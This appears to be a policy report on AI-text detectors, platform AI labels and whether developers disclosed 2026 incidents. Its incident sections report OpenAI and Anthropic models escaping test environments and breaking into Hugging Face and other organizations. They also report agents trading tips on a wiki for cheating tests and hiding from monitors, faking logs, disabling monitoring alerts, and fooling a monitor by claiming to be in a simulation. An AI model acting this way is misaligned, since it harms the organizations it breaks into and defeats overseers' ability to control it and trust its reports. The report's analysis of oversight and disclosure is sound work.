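The best detectors now do better than this. At Pangram's false alarm rate of 1 in 5,000, about two of the 9,900 human authors would be falsely accused, against 86 correct flags. But that rate is uncertain because it comes from a single false alarm in 5,000 abstracts, all from one journal. Nakajima and Mizuno calculate that the true rate could be as high as 0.11 percent, which would mean 11 false accusations.

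A correct flag can also lead to a false accusation. Suppose that in the first example a tenth of the 1,710 correctly flagged papers used AI only for editing that the journal's rules exempt. Those 171 papers needed no declaration, and there are twice as many of them as false alarms. A better detector would not solve this problem, because it would still correctly flag the AI editing.

For this reason, a journal should not punish anyone on a score alone, but it can use the score to decide whom to ask for evidence. NeurIPS did this with 123 papers, whose authors had to supply a version history showing the paper before any AI use, just after the largest AI edits, and as submitted. They also had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance. This is much closer to a real audit, because it examines records of how the paper was written. The requirement may be hard on honest authors who kept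 no drafts, so journals would need to announce it before people start writing.

NeurIPS nonetheless rejected 77 papers on the detector's score alone, all with at least 90 percent of their text flagged. The organizers had tested the detector on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT, and none scored as high as 50 percent. But a true false-alarm rate of nearly 2 percent could still produce that result. Requiring nearly every passage to be flagged prevents fewer false alarms than it seems to, because one person usually writes the whole paper, and if their style resembles a chatbot's in one passage, it probably does in the others.

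A second detector can provide some protection against false accusations. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which an older version of Pangram had labeled AI-written. The two detectors gave different results for 118 articles, and in 108 of those cases only Pangram labeled the article AI-written. A journal that acted only when both detectors flagged a paper would accuse fewer people but miss more AI text.

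*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), the study behind the Chicago brief, recommends choosing a tolerable error rate first and then looking for a detector that meets it. Only Pangram could meet a false-positive limit of 0.5 percent without losing accuracy. Even that limit would allow about 50 false accusations among 9,900 human authors, which may be acceptable if a flag leads only to a polite query, but not if it leads to a finding of misconduct.

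Detectors are much better suited to estimating the true total. In the first example, a detector run on all 10,000 papers would flag 18.8 percent of them. Subtracting the 1 percent false positive rate and dividing by 89 percent, the difference between the sensitivity and the false positive rate, gives the correct share of 20 percent. This estimate doesn't require accusing any author, but it does require knowing the detector's sensitivity. If the detector caught only 60 percent of AI papers, the same 18.8 percent would imply that AI had written about 30 percent of all the papers.

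### Labels that platforms apply

Employers can withhold tax because they know how much they pay, but a social media platform often doesn't know where a video came from unless it reads a mark added by the AI tool's maker or runs a detector. Journalists have tested how well platforms identify AI content by posting some without declaring it and counting how many posts were labelled.

In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools. The same month, The Washington Post confirmed that a video from OpenAI's Sora carried a valid provenance record, then uploaded it to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see. All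 eight platforms removed the record, so viewers couldn't check it themselves.

When Indicator repeated its test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, most platforms had improved:

| Platform | Share of AI posts labeled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

The result depended on the tool that made the content, the device used for the upload and the platform. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything from OpenAI's models, according to the news-industry standards body IPTC. Meta didn't seem to be adding Content Credentials to files from its own meta.ai, although it helps run the group behind the standard. The results for OpenAI's files suggest that much of the failure comes from companies not using the technology, so it can be fixed.

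The people who made these test posts deliberately declared nothing. AI Forensics instead looked at AI images that turned up in search results, where the uploader could have added a label. About half of the images on TikTok had a label, as did 23 percent of those on Instagram, though the Instagram figure is based on only 13 posts.

When a platform labels only some AI-generated images, a missing label is weak evidence that an image is genuine. If 200 of 1,000 images are AI-generated and the platform labels half of those, 100 of the 900 unlabeled images are still AI-generated, or 11 percent. At Instagram's labeling rate of 14 percent, the figure is about 18 percent, close to the 20 percent a viewer would assume without any labels. A viewer who takes unlabeled images to be genuine would be worse off than one who had never heard of the labels.

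All of these tests came before the European and Californian marking duties took effect, so labeling may have improved since. X is testing automatic detection and tagging of AI posts (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). Instagram had the worst record of applying labels itself. It is now placing more of the responsibility for disclosure on the people who post (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*).

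### Deezer's labels on AI music

Deezer shows how well a platform can check uploads with a good detector. It receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and such tracks made up more than half of new uploads on peak days in June 2026. Its software looks for traces, usually inaudible, that AI music generators leave in the sound. The traces differ between generators, so the software can often identify which one made a track. Since 2025, Deezer has labeled these tracks for listeners and kept them out of its recommendations, whatever the uploader says about them.

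On a day with 90,000 AI tracks and 90,000 human ones, Deezer would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones, based on its error rates. AI music is so common among its uploads that nearly every flag is correct. Deezer tries to reduce mistakes further by labeling whole albums instead of single tracks.

Deezer also has an easier task than a journal. It looks for tracks that AI generated entirely, so it doesn't need to decide how much AI helped a human musician. Its detector works best on music from popular generators such as Suno and Udio, and Deezer generally needs examples from a new tool to be sure of recognizing its output. Until recently, a wrongly flagged musician lost Deezer's recommendations but stayed on the service.

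In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would also delete AI tracks that nobody had streamed for six months and those used for streaming fraud. This means a false alarm can now do more damage. If Deezer wrongly labels an unknown musician's album as AI and stops recommending it, the album is less likely to find listeners, and Deezer could delete it after six months without a stream. Deezer has a strong reason to act, since up to 85 percent of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, but musicians should be able to contest the label before their work is deleted. A few early recordings or project files would often be enough to resolve the dispute.

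### Searchable logs of what people generate

An AI company could keep a copy of everything its models write instead of watermarking it. A journal could then submit a manuscript and ask for matches. This would be the closest equivalent to a wage report, because the company could look up which account produced the text and what its owner had asked for. The company might also be able to tell whether the chatbot had corrected a paragraph or written it, which neither a watermark nor a detector can reliably show.

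Dathathri and colleagues object that this requires storing and accessing every interaction with the model, which raises privacy concerns. The comparison with wages supports their objection. An employer sends the tax office only a few legally specified numbers a year about each employee, whereas a chatbot's log might contain a user's medical symptoms, a draft of a resignation letter and questions about a divorce. Keeping all of that searchable to catch authors who misdescribe their editing seems disproportionate, and thieves or prosecutors might use the logs for other purposes.

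Companies could reduce the risk by storing only hashes of short passages and answering only whether a text matches. But anyone with a copy of an anonymous letter could still find out whether a chatbot had helped write it. Small edits would also break many matches, and no company would have logs from open-weight models that people run at home.

A better compromise would be to let authors release their own records. An author flagged by a detector could ask the chatbot company to confirm a particular conversation to the journal, while other people's conversations stayed private. This would mostly help honest authors clear themselves. A dishonest author could release a harmless conversation and hide another account, so the journal should treat the record as evidence in the author's favor, not as proof.

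Detection can compromise privacy even without logs. A journal that sends a manuscript to an outside detector shares confidential work with another company, which is why NeurIPS made sure that Pangram would retain none of its data. The risk is greater for peer reviewers, who could lose their anonymity. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 could identify who wrote 55 percent of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, from the text alone. An editor who uses such a model to check whether a reviewer used AI could just as easily use it to identify the reviewer.

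## Did AI developers report the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Several similar incidents came to light over the next two months. Together, these incidents are the first good test of whether AI developers report their own accidents, because outsiders now know roughly when most of them happened, who noticed them and when the public found out.

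| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | Public since |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face | July 16 (OpenAI's role: July 21) |
| Anthropic's models break into three organizations | From April | Anthropic, on July 24 | July 30 |
| An earlier version of an Anthropic model does the same | January | Anthropic, in August | After August 31 |
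| Models overstep the limits of a British government test | From July 25 | The government's testers, on July 28 | Early August |
| OpenAI's models break into a website during a contractor's test | Not stated | The contractor, by July 29 | August 4 |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | From mid-May | The wiki's moderators, by June | Early September |

### How OpenAI learned what its models had done

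Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. According to a technical report OpenAI published on August 26, the company noticed suspicious activity inside its own network on July 19, contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials on July 20, and concluded that same day that the activity was probably connected to the attack.

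California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gives a different order of events in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began a lawsuit against OpenAI in November. He writes that the company claims to have learned of the problem only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. If OpenAI's report is right, its monitoring did find something on its own, but only six days after the attack had ended. In both accounts, Hugging Face, the victim, knew about the attack before OpenAI did.

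Once OpenAI had made the connection, it went public within a day, much faster than the 15 days SB 53 allows for reportable incidents. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had good reason to look for the attacker, so staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI. OpenAI deserves more credit for a separate disclosure on July 20. According to KQED, it said it had paused another unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

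OpenAI had also missed several chances to find the problem earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after another alarm, responders found that agents had taken control of part of the test infrastructure. OpenAI shut that part down and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, but by the next day agents were on the internet again.

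The leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand at the time how significant the agents' messages were, so some employees had seen parts of the problem weeks before anyone put them together. If a reporting deadline starts when a company "discovers" an incident, the law therefore has to specify whose knowledge counts. If the team's observations in late May had counted as discovering a reportable incident, the 15-day deadline would have passed around June 10, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. If the count had started on July 20, the deadline would have been August 4.

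OpenAI was much quicker to report the software flaw that the agents had used. It told the software's maker on July 6, the day after responders found the damage. The security industry's long-standing custom of reporting such flaws probably helped, but no comparable custom existed for reporting what the models had done.

### Anthropic's search

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began its review on July 23 and stopped all cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents, which involved six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. It notified the victims and its testing contractor, Irregular, on July 27, and published its account on July 30.

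The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic therefore disclosed them when nobody outside the company seemed likely to, and the simple deterrence model predicts that a company in that position will stay silent. The timing did make disclosure less damaging than usual, because OpenAI's incident was already in the news and Anthropic could point out several differences, including that it had found the break-ins through its own review. Still, a company that cared only about avoiding bad publicity could have skipped the review.

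Anthropic's first search missed some test runs with internet access, which the company found in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One of them contained a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic explains that it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The company might never have found the January incident if it hadn't been preparing records for an outsider.

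Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent. Claude then reviewed those, a task that would have taken one person more than 380 years of full-time work at five minutes per transcript. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has few other incidents of this kind, but finding four known incidents again is a weak test of a search. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The actual search would also probably miss a model that misbehaved inside Anthropic's own network without using the internet.

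An AI reviewer can also be misled. Anthropic tested several monitors on the original three incidents and found that one kind would have missed the incident that worried the company most, the break-in by Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated that claim as true.

Anthropic had at first believed much the same thing. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model's behavior doesn't match what its developers intend. On this account, the models had attacked real companies because they thought the companies were part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing. It now regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

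The July report was prompt and described the break-ins it covered correctly, but its explanation of their cause was too favorable to the company. This supports Arnold and Llerena's suggestion that laws should require a short notice first and a thorough report later. A company that must explain an incident within days will often have to guess, and it may well choose the explanation that makes it look best.

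### What testers and outsiders found

Organizations that test models for developers can also be the first to notice an incident. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, began a cybersecurity test on July 25. Three days later, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. It identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the limits of the test.

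OpenAI (2026) says the institute told it on August 3 that two of the events involved its model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published this the next day. Another company's models were responsible for the other 17. OpenAI did not name that company, but Anthropic has mentioned an incident that the institute reported from its testing of Claude Mythos 5.

On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests. Anthropic had told Irregular about its own incidents two days earlier, which may have prompted Irregular to check its work for OpenAI. If so, Hugging Face's discovery led to the others. It forced OpenAI to explain itself, and that explanation led Anthropic to search its records and find its own incidents.

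In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In July, KQED had listed Meta among the developers that had revealed no such failures, and warned that their silence didn't mean they had none.

The German wiki incident is the clearest example of a developer staying silent. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki, a site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had used the site for about two months to exchange tips on cheating in their tests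 and hiding from human monitors. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The posts stopped abruptly after visits that the researchers linked to OpenAI, which suggests that the company had noticed the activity and shut the agents down.

OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in early September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial does not cover executives.

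OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That could justify publishing a short notice instead of a full report, but it's a poor reason for publishing nothing. People who know of one such incident can't tell whether there have been two or 20, and they need the number to judge whether the company's safeguards are improving.

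OpenAI also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. It admitted that its own practices "need to expand", CTech reports. On September 16, OpenAI published a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning model behavior from the previous six months.

Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had already asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the European Commission, which received a report about the wiki but would not say when. If the report arrived before Reuters published its story, the legal duty gave officials information that Congress couldn't get by asking. Otherwise, the Commission may have learned about the incident from the news.

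### Whether the law required a report

OpenAI probably had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack to California, though this is less certain than state officials have suggested. Most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the attack caused none of these. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the models accessed five customer datasets, but that kind of harm doesn't count.

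That leaves only the category for models that deceive their developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but might also just have used every available means to solve the task. Nobody outside the company knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR published an independent report. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This makes it much easier to argue that the models deceived OpenAI.

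The law's exclusion for safety evaluations covers only those designed to elicit the behavior in question. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skills in a closed environment, not to see whether models would deceive their developer or attack another company. Their reading fits the wording of the law better than that of KQED, which concluded that the law excludes the attack because it happened during a safety evaluation.

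The event must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is the hardest part to show. Arnold and Llerena argue that most improvements in AI models make serious harm more possible, and that an attack which injured nobody falls far short of the mass harm the law is meant to prevent. But the law lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among its catastrophic risks, and hundreds of agents had just carried out such an attack, which lasted more than two days.

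The law doesn't define how large an increase in risk has to be to count. Suppose an expert had put the chance of a billion-dollar attack by AI agents at 1 in 10,000 per year, and raised it to 1 in 1,000 after reading about the Hugging Face incident. The risk would be ten times as high but still small, and a lawyer could argue that the increase was large enough or that it wasn't.

Officials also need an incident's details to judge whether it demonstrates increased risk, but they get a report only if the developer has already decided that it does. Arnold and Llerena therefore want reporting duties to cover unexpected events and safety failures, with fewer conditions that companies must assess themselves.

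Anthropic's incidents fit the definition even less well. Its models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration, and the company found no sign that Claude had tried to conceal its actions. An event that OpenAI disclosed in October comes closer to fitting. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the company had found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations wouldn't apply. The public can't check whether OpenAI reported this to the state, because California keeps such reports confidential.

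At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That was before METR described the faked logs and more than two weeks before OpenAI published its technical report. Unless the state had private information, it reached its conclusion without some of the best evidence of deception.

A spokesperson for the agency later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is sensible, since some breaches, such as a lost laptop, could happen at any business. But Arnold and Llerena call the Hugging Face attack the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems that the public couldn't yet use, and officials would have strong reason to hear about such an event before anyone got hurt.

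Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. If so, California's reporting duty would initially produce no reports. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, the broader bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

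SB 1047 would also have required annual audits by outside auditors. An audit might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, but it could have missed a problem that developed between May and July.

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but since the attack they have publicly called for a stronger SB 53. Companies that already disclose incidents have a commercial reason to want a stronger law, because a legal duty to disclose would also apply to competitors that say nothing. California already requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches, but no law required OpenAI to tell the public that its models had done the hacking.

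### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

SB 53 didn't produce a report, but other laws let officials demand information. On August 3, a coalition of 15 states asked OpenAI to be transparent about the attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. Bonta announced California's investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30.

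On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and endangered people by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Bonta wants the court to order changes to the company's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of the two defendants.

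The penalties could be very small. OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court found that each of the two defendants committed one violation per incident, 80 incidents would bring $400,000 in penalties. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement or each misled customer. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could also cost much more than the penalties.

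OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. That is at most about a third of the incidents it admitted to, and it is the closest anyone has come to measuring how completely a frontier developer discloses incidents to the public.

The figure doesn't account for severity. A "loss of control" could mean anything from an attack on another company to an agent that briefly opened a forbidden website, and OpenAI may have disclosed the most serious cases. The law didn't require it to publish any of the incidents. The figure also includes only the 80 incidents that OpenAI noticed. If it noticed half of all incidents, it publicly disclosed about 17 percent of the total.

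Bonta alleges that OpenAI has refused to provide details of all the incidents. According to the complaint, the company answered the subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also called the company's response to the attack extensive and transparent, citing its technical reports and new disclosure framework.

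No court has ruled on any of this yet, but the threat of legal consequences behind the subpoena has already produced a number that OpenAI had not volunteered. However, OpenAI's own admissions now appear in a complaint against it, so lawyers at other developers might advise recording fewer incidents or describing them more vaguely. A law that protected developers who report honestly, as aviation authorities protect pilots, would reduce that risk.

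Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, Europe's larger fines would not apply to incidents during tests, the kind developers had most often in 2026.

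### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

OpenAI faces a separate accusation under SB 53 over its published safety reports. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing risks and to follow it. In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken this rule at least three times in 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

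OpenAI's framework, published in May, commits it to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company is supposed to assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk. But the safety reports it published with GPT-5.6's preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no tiers.

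They did contain assessments under another OpenAI policy, the Preparedness Framework, which put Astra in its highest category for cyber risk. According to the Midas Project, that policy doesn't include an assessment of loss of control, so the missing tier concerned the danger that the summer's incidents had revealed.

OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with SB 53. It calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and says the newer framework explains how its practices align with specific legal requirements. OpenAI doesn't explain in this reply why the tiers are missing. It may have assigned them internally, in which case the dispute would be about whether it also had to publish them. If a court agreed with the Midas Project, the maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million.

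The Midas Project could make this accusation without access to OpenAI's internal records because anyone can spot a missing tier by comparing the framework with the safety reports. Outsiders can't spot a missing incident report unless they already know about the incident. Rules that require a company to publish something with every new model are therefore much easier for outsiders to enforce than rules that require incident reports.

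One weakness of this kind of rule is that companies choose what their frameworks contain, as Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, points out. A developer that promises very little will have few promises to break, and if authorities punish only broken promises, other companies may make vaguer ones.

### What remains unknown

Outsiders discovered some of the 2026 incidents and prompted the discovery of others. But the Hugging Face attack is a misleading guide to how often victims notice, because people heard about it so quickly only because the victim had noticed. Anthropic's incidents are a better sample, since the company found them by searching its own records, whether or not anyone had complained. Neither of the two victims the company reached had noticed. Two is a tiny number, but it suggests that authorities can't rely on victims to reveal what developers leave out.

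The victims also had damaged systems to investigate. If a model copies itself to another machine inside a developer's own network, or disables a monitor there, no outside company has such evidence. Outsiders found the wiki posts because the agents had written them on public pages, and an equally long exchange on a private server might still be secret.

The number of known incidents at each company is a poor guide to safety for the same reason. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents taken from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may describe more of what it finds, so these counts don't show that its models misbehave seven times as often. Companies shared two further incidents with METR anonymously, which suggests that some will disclose more when nobody can identify them.

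## Who can check what a developer reports about its own incidents?

When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had its own logs, so the public didn't have to rely on OpenAI's account alone. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that Hugging Face published its technical account four weeks before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's account included lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's was almost entirely prose.

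A victim's logs are the nearest equivalent to an employer's wage report. Other outsiders may also have records of an incident, but few of them have to report it:

| Possible witness | What it can see | Duty to tell an AI regulator | What could keep it quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Damage to its own systems | None | Not noticing, or fear of bad publicity |
| Cloud provider | Accounts, traffic and computer use | None | Its contract, or a stake in the developer |
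| Testing partner | The tests it runs | None | A confidentiality agreement, or fear of losing work |
| Business customer | How a released product behaves | In the EU, for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Dependence on the supplier |
| Employee | Potentially everything, including internal tests | None | Fear of losing a job or shares |

Victims may have other duties. Companies listed on US stock exchanges, for example, must tell investors about a serious cyberattack. But these duties don't require a victim to find out who attacked it. At first, Hugging Face knew only that its attacker was an AI agent. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

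A single outsider often can't see enough to recognize an incident. In one of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, Claude Mythos 5 got a disposable email address and used it to register with PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It then published a malicious package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. The email provider, PyPI and the owners of the 15 systems each had a small part of the record, but none could easily tell that a model had escaped from a test.

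A tax office can match an employer's report to an employee's return because both carry the same taxpayer number. Nobody collects and matches the traces that AI models leave. Developers could help by giving a regulator the internet addresses their test systems use, but this would have solved only part of the problem in July, because OpenAI's agents also went online through another company's cloud.

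That cloud belonged to Modal Labs. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cited reports that the agents had exploited a vulnerability in a Modal customer's environment. Modal said the agents had not compromised its own infrastructure. A cloud provider can usually see who rented a machine, when it ran and how much data it sent, without reading the data. But some of the largest providers have invested in the developers they serve, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic, so they may lose money if they expose an incident.

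Testing partners see much more of what a model does. Since the summer, Anthropic has asked organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor each test continuously and to stop the test if the model exceeds its limits (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). This should give partners better records of incidents. But the published practices don't include reporting incidents to a public authority, and a contractor that wants more work from Anthropic has little reason to do so on its own.

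Business customers can notice problems with released products more easily than problems in a developer's tests. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model, which no customer was using.

### Employees who speak up

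If a model misbehaves only inside the company, employees may be the only human witnesses. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing "covered employees" who report certain concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

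A covered employee is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices strange traffic while maintaining servers might not qualify, and a contractor's staff wouldn't. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted.

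California's general whistleblower law also protects other employees, but mainly when they report suspected violations of law, which leaves a gap for incidents that a company has no duty to disclose. If Cal OES is right that the Hugging Face attack didn't have to be reported, an engineer who told the state about it might have had no violation to report. SB 53 doesn't list journalists among the people an employee may tell, so it probably wouldn't protect the OpenAI employees who spoke to Reuters about the German wiki.

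A hidden incident is much more likely to be reported when more people feel safe enough to speak. If 50 employees know about an incident and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will. If only the ten who work on risk feel safe enough to speak, that chance falls to about 10 percent. If better protection raised each of the 50 employees' chance to 3 percent, the chance of at least one report would be 78 percent. That would be just enough to make reporting cheaper than silence for a company that faces California's maximum fine of $1 million and expects disclosure to cost it $3 million.

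The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people, protecting contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports of violations of the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office also has an online channel that accepts anonymous reports. An engineer in San Francisco can use the channel, but may not be able to rely on European law to get their job back if a Californian employer fires them.

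The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill, would cover contractors too. As Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in 2025, the bill would protect people who report substantial and specific dangers to public safety even if the company has broken no law, which would close the main gap in California's protections. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and twice their lost pay.

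These protections help only after an employee decides to take the risk, and AI employees may have a lot of money at stake. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they agreed not to criticize the company. OpenAI then dropped the condition. An employee whose shares are worth millions may still prefer not to publicize something that would lower their value.

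### Paying people to report

Tax authorities can offset some of that loss by paying informants. The IRS generally has to give them 15 to 30 percent of the money it collects in a large case because of their evidence. In 2012 it paid $104 million to Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker who revealed how the Swiss bank helped Americans hide money. Random audits usually missed such offshore wealth. Birkenfeld also went to prison for helping a client evade tax, which may have discouraged other accomplices from coming forward.

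The IRS whistleblower program recovers little compared with what people evade. In fiscal year 2024, the IRS paid whistleblowers about $124 million in awards on about $475 million of collections. Those collections equal less than a thousandth of the annual tax gap. Large awards often take around ten years, because the IRS pays only once the taxpayer can no longer contest the bill. The collections don't include tax that people paid because they feared an informant, so the total understates the program's value.

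There is better evidence that rewards make employees more willing to speak. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where informants can often claim a share of what the government recovers, but only 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The risks of speaking were severe, since 82 percent of the employees whose names became public said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

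SB 53 offers no reward for reporting, and a percentage of its fines would be small. Thirty percent of the $1 million maximum is $300,000, which many AI researchers could earn in less than a year. A state could instead pay fixed sums, funded by fees on developers. It would need to limit payment to information that an investigator had confirmed, and to base the amount on how early the report came as well as how serious the incident was. If the amount depended only on seriousness, an employee might wait for a small problem to grow before reporting it.

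### The terms of three outside reviews

A company can also invite outsiders to examine its records. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike after the July attack to validate its main findings, and worked with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, on a separate assessment of how the models had behaved.

Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six unpaid days at OpenAI. OpenAI limited their examination to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. The three agreed with the company on seven questions about what the models had done and why, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and plans to prevent a repeat. The period also left out the message boards that agents had been using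 in training since May.

The reviewers also didn't see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their remit. They produced an independent account of the models' behavior, but couldn't determine whether OpenAI was right about when it had noticed the problem or why its alarms had failed.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents could already produce the answers to their test. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it into accepting those answers as legitimate.

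The reviewers needed more time and data than OpenAI had first planned. The company invited them for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later invited them back twice, and they ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, most of which came from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The first batch alone would have been much less representative. To check whether the larger set was complete, the reviewers took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity.

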